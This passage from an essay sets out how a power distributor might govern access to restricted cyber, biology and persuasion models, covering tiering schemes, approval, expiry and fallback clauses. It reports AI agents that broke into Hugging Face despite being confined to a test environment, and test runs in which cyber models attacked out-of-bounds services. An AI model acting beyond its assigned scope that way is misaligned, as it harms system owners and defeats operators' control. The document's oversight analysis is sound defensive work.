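For example, an engineer might use GPT-5.6-Cyber to read a copy of the billing code on a machine with no network connection, while a colleague might leave the same model to attack a test server all night. The first two answers are the same for both uses, so each needs trained users and an approved task. Only the second needs a firewall and somebody on call to stop the model. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* similarly advises teams to tighten controls as they give the model more freedom.

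The questions also cover models that no developer restricts. Without applying to anyone, an employee could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model that may already match Mythos Preview. A policy that covers only "restricted programmes" would not apply to it. Under the four questions, the distributor would treat it as a strong cyber model whose safeguards any user can remove. An ordinary public chatbot given a password for the live dispatch system would also face strict rules because of what it can reach.

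### A similar proposal for regulators

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want regulators to decide who may use a model partly by what it can do. They propose three tiers:

- **AI for Learning** consists of deliberately limited models that anyone may download and use anonymously.
- **AI for Exploration** consists of stronger models for research and business. Users register, prove their identity and accept monitoring as capability rises.
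- **Full-Scale Frontier AI** consists of the most capable models. Only vetted organisations may use them, developers keep the weights private, and regulators can trace every use to somebody accountable.

A model receives a tier from 1 to 3 on each of four measures: capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its domain (D), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (S). The highest result becomes its overall tier:

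T = max{T<sub>C</sub>, T<sub>A</sub>, T<sub>D</sub>, T<sub>S</sub>}

If a coding agent scores 2 for capability, 1 for domain and 2 for safety, but 3 for autonomy, it belongs in Tier 3. A developer cannot lower the tier by calling the agent educational.

Toh and Jain measure autonomy on a five-level scale that the distributor could copy directly:

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Responds only to direct prompts |
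| 1 | Uses tools within a single turn, with a person confirming |
| 2 | Carries out plans of several steps, with checks by a person |
| 3 | Works for long periods with authority to act on outside systems |
| 4 | Can acquire resources, create other agents or change how it runs |

Levels 3 and 4 push a model towards the top tier even if its test scores are modest, because a single mistake can do more damage when nobody is checking.

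Using the highest score makes sense for a regulator, who can't see how every customer will set up a model. The distributor can, so it would lose useful information by reducing four answers to one number. GPT-5.6-Cyber would be in Tier 3 both on the disconnected machine and on the test server, although the two uses need different precautions. Keeping the answers separate avoids this problem, but makes the policy harder to memorise than one with three tiers.

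The proposal is also vague about the hardest boundary, the one between Tiers 2 and 3. Toh and Jain say that tests for dangerous capabilities should be the main way to draw it, in keeping with the thresholds AI companies already use, but they set no scores. They want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers. They also concede that weights leak, that some developers will publish strong models anyway, and that restricting the best models concentrates power. No regulator has tried the system, so the distributor should use its scale without waiting for anyone to assign tiers.

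The advice to boards is even less specific. In their Allens briefing, Bloch and colleagues suggest that boards first ask whether the company has a "model‑agnostic, principles‑based" approach to AI governance. They also suggest asking how the board will know if the risk changes and how often the company reviews people's access. These questions are useful, but a manager who wants to give a new model to six engineers still needs to know which duties apply. The briefing is also about "Mythos-class" threats, a label that became less precise as the models improved. Anthropic released the stronger Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after Mythos 5.1.

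### Whether anyone can measure capability in advance

The first of the four questions is hard to answer before people have used a model. After several days of tests on Astra in August, OpenAI could not yet rule out critical cyber capabilities. By the release on 3 September, it had rated the model Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

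Different testers can also reach different conclusions. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cybersecurity tasks. The AI security lab Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*). Scores from different companies are hard to compare too. Anthropic lists 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for GPT-6 Cyber on CyScenarioBench, but notes that the companies' scores come from different tasks.

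The distributor also cannot rely on test results that are a few months old. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that the company's models scored 27% on one kind of hacking challenge in August 2025 and 76% in November.

An electricity company can't measure a model's capability better than OpenAI can, but it needs only a rough category to choose its duties. OpenAI rates both Astra and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, so the electricity company would select and train users of both in the same way, even if one model is slightly stronger. It can answer the other three questions from its approval documents, tool settings and network tests.

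If a model's category is uncertain, the distributor should start with the stricter one. Toh and Jain place a model one tier higher until its developer supplies the missing safety evidence, and OpenAI plans as though each new model could reach High, the rating below Critical. This will sometimes delay a harmless model, so the policy should require the security chief to settle the category within 30 days. A trial on 20 old security jobs with known answers, run on isolated copies of the distributor's systems, would help. OpenAI advises customers changing models to run representative requests on both and compare the results.

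Twenty jobs won't show everything a model can do, and the settings may not show how independently it will act. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were supposed to stay inside a test environment. The distributor should therefore judge what a model can reach by what the network physically allows, even if the model has instructions to go no further.

### Clauses that keep the policy current

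The distributor can add five clauses to its basic policy.

| Clause | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Fresh approval | A use needs a new check when the model, its safeguards, its independence, its reach or its purpose changes, or after the model acts outside its scope. |
| Expiry | Every approval ends after six months, or on the model's shutdown date if that comes first. |
| Annexes | Nobody uses a restricted capability in a domain for which the company has no annex. |
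| Fallback | Every service that relies on a restricted model has an approved substitute, which staff test every six months. |
| Relaxation | The security chief may drop a duty that only limits who has a capability once a public model can do the same work. Duties that protect systems or people remain. |

#### Fresh approval and expiry

The check has to be quick because changes are frequent. Riley counts four specialised cyber models from OpenAI in 2026, and Anthropic released four Mythos models between April and November. That is about one new model a month, not counting changes to tiers or terms.

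One engineer can compare the old and new answers to the four questions, usually in about an hour. If nothing has become riskier, the engineer records the result and work continues. If the model has gained a capability, lost a safeguard or been connected to another system, staff stop using it for that task until the security chief approves the change. The engineer should keep dated copies of the terms to make the comparison easier. Anthropic lets customers download their application and terms as a PDF.

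If approvals have an expiry date, the company can find changes that nobody noticed when it renews them. An expiry date is safer than a review date because access ends if everyone forgets to review the approval. Six months is long enough to avoid constant paperwork, if the company also checks each new model when it arrives. An approval could still expire during a break-in, so the duty manager should be able to extend it once, for up to a week.

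#### Separate annexes

The main policy can set the rules for accounts, logs, expiry and removal. An annex for each domain states who can judge the model's work, who can authorise it and what counts as an incident.

One model may need two annexes, one for each risk domain. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. Approval in one domain doesn't carry over to the other. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so an approved red team is still subject to the usual biology blocks.

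#### A fallback that works

Developers usually give notice before retiring a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but warns that it may give as little as two weeks for preview models. It may also give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. OpenAI gave 88 days' notice for GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose API name includes "preview".

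Access to a model may end without notice after a government order or a security incident. Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos together in June, so a second model from the same company may be a poor substitute. Another developer's restricted model is useful only if the distributor already has approval, since a review can take weeks. Customers who use Mythos through a cloud provider also wait about five business days after approval. For urgent work, the substitute should be a public model or one that runs on the distributor's own machines.

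The substitute may be riskier than the model it replaces. OpenAI tested whether its cyber models would stay within their assigned targets by surrounding a difficult task with other, deliberately vulnerable services. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked an out-of-bounds service in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. If the distributor lost the newer model and went back to the older one, it would first need to check its network isolation.

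#### When to relax the rules

Restrictions should ease when a capability becomes common. The release of a public version isn't enough to show this, because Fable's filters block much of the work the distributor wants Mythos for. A better test is to run the distributor's list of refused tasks on public models every quarter.

Once a public model completes every task on the list, the red team no longer needs the restricted one, and the distributor can close the team's accounts for it. The distributor can also let more staff do the work, because limiting the number of users no longer keeps the capability from anyone. The rules on isolation, written permission and logging should stay, because the public model could still damage a live substation.

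The distributor can't relax anything that a developer's contract still requires. It can only stop using that developer's model.

### Three test cases

Two of these cases involve the distributor. An electricity company has no use for a biology model, so the other case involves an invented vaccine institute that has copied the distributor's policy.

| Question | GPT-6 Cyber | GPT-Rosalind | An invented persuasion model |
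|---|---|---|---|
| What can it do? | Find and exploit unknown software flaws | Analyse biological data and plan experiments | Change people's minds better than a skilled campaigner |
| Which safeguards has the developer removed? | Many refusals of offensive security work | Depends on the tier | Limits on tailoring arguments to one person |
| How independently does it act? | Can carry out long attacks | Mostly answers questions, unless the institute connects it to equipment | Can hold thousands of conversations at once |
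| What can it reach? | A copy of the substation network | Research data, and possibly DNA suppliers or laboratory robots | The distributor's customers |

#### GPT-6 Cyber

Most of the policy carries over to the new model, including the rules on devices, workspaces, isolation and second approvals. The model still needs a new check because OpenAI rates it Critical, while GPT-5.6-Cyber was rated High. The distributor also needs OpenAI's separate approval for the model.

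The red team may need help from another department. According to ETV Bharat, the industrial security company Dragos tested the model in a mock power plant, where it found two unknown flaws in software that manages data for protective relays. These devices signal circuit breakers to cut the current. The flaws could expose the relays' settings and the logic that trips the breakers. A penetration tester may be able to confirm such a flaw without knowing how a changed setting would affect the grid, so the cyber annex should require a protection engineer to review the findings.

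The rule doesn't settle how much GPT-6 Cyber's better behaviour should count. In conditions like OpenAI's test, without safety instructions, the red team would expect fewer than one run in 1,000 to go out of bounds, compared with about 55 for GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI added the instructions, it saw no violations by GPT-6 Cyber. These results might justify fewer interruptions on a test server, but OpenAI designed the test, and even one bad run on a live grid could be unacceptable. The distributor should keep the model on copies of its systems.

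#### GPT-Rosalind

The institute can keep the rules on named tasks, personal accounts, logs and expiry. Moving from OpenAI's Discovery tier to its Research tier would trigger a new check because the safeguards change. The distributor's one-hour deadline for reporting misuse meets the 24-hour limit in OpenAI's main biology programme.

The rest of the cyber annex is of little use for a biology model. A biosafety committee has to authorise the work, and a virologist has to judge whether the model's answers are correct and whether they are dangerous. Reach also means something different, because connecting the model to an ordering system for synthetic DNA may be a bigger change than giving it access to another server, although each might involve only one new password.

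Isolation offers less protection here because the dangerous product may be a paragraph of advice, which a scientist can remember and take home. The committee therefore has to review some prompts before anyone submits them, but it can't tell from the four questions which ones. Reviewing every prompt would make the model nearly useless, while approving only broad projects could let a dangerous prompt through.

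The relaxation clause also needs more caution. When a software flaw becomes easier to exploit, a company can often install a patch. If public models became equally good at designing a dangerous virus, the institute would have no similar fix to protect its neighbours. It might allow more staff to use the model for routine analysis, but the committee should continue to review the dangerous work.

#### A model restricted for its power to persuade

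Suppose a developer releases an exceptionally persuasive model and gives only approved organisations access. The distributor wants to use it to persuade customers to move their electricity use away from winter evenings, when the grid is under strain. Toh and Jain list persuasion among the dangerous capabilities that developers should test for, and mass communication among the domains where failure has serious consequences. Under their proposal, the model would probably be in Tier 3.

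The rules on accounts, expiry and a named task carry over easily. The test for a simpler tool might rule out the model, because a discount on off-peak electricity could work just as well. If it didn't, the distributor would need people it doesn't usually employ in its security team, such as a psychologist, a consumer lawyer and someone who works with vulnerable customers. They would have to consider, for example, whether the model could persuade a frail man to turn off his heating on a freezing night.

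Testing is also difficult because the distributor can't try the model on an isolated copy of a customer, as it can with a server. It could begin with paid volunteers who know they are talking to a persuasive AI, then ask them a week later whether they still agree with their decisions. But the warning may make them harder to persuade, so the trial could make the model look safer than it is. Logging the conversations would help investigators but would also create a detailed record of which arguments work on each person.

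The policy doesn't resolve the question of permission. The manager responsible for the crew app can agree to an attack on it, but no manager can agree on a customer's behalf to have the customer's mind changed. It would help if the distributor asked each customer, but it would have to do so without using the model. Even then, the four questions don't cover how much persuasion is acceptable when the cause is good.

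Even if every energy company had the same model, the distributor's board would still have to decide what it is willing to do to customers. The distributor would have less reason to guard its accounts, but its customers would need more protection from persuasion. Under the annex clause, the model stays switched off until the board makes that decision and approves an annex.
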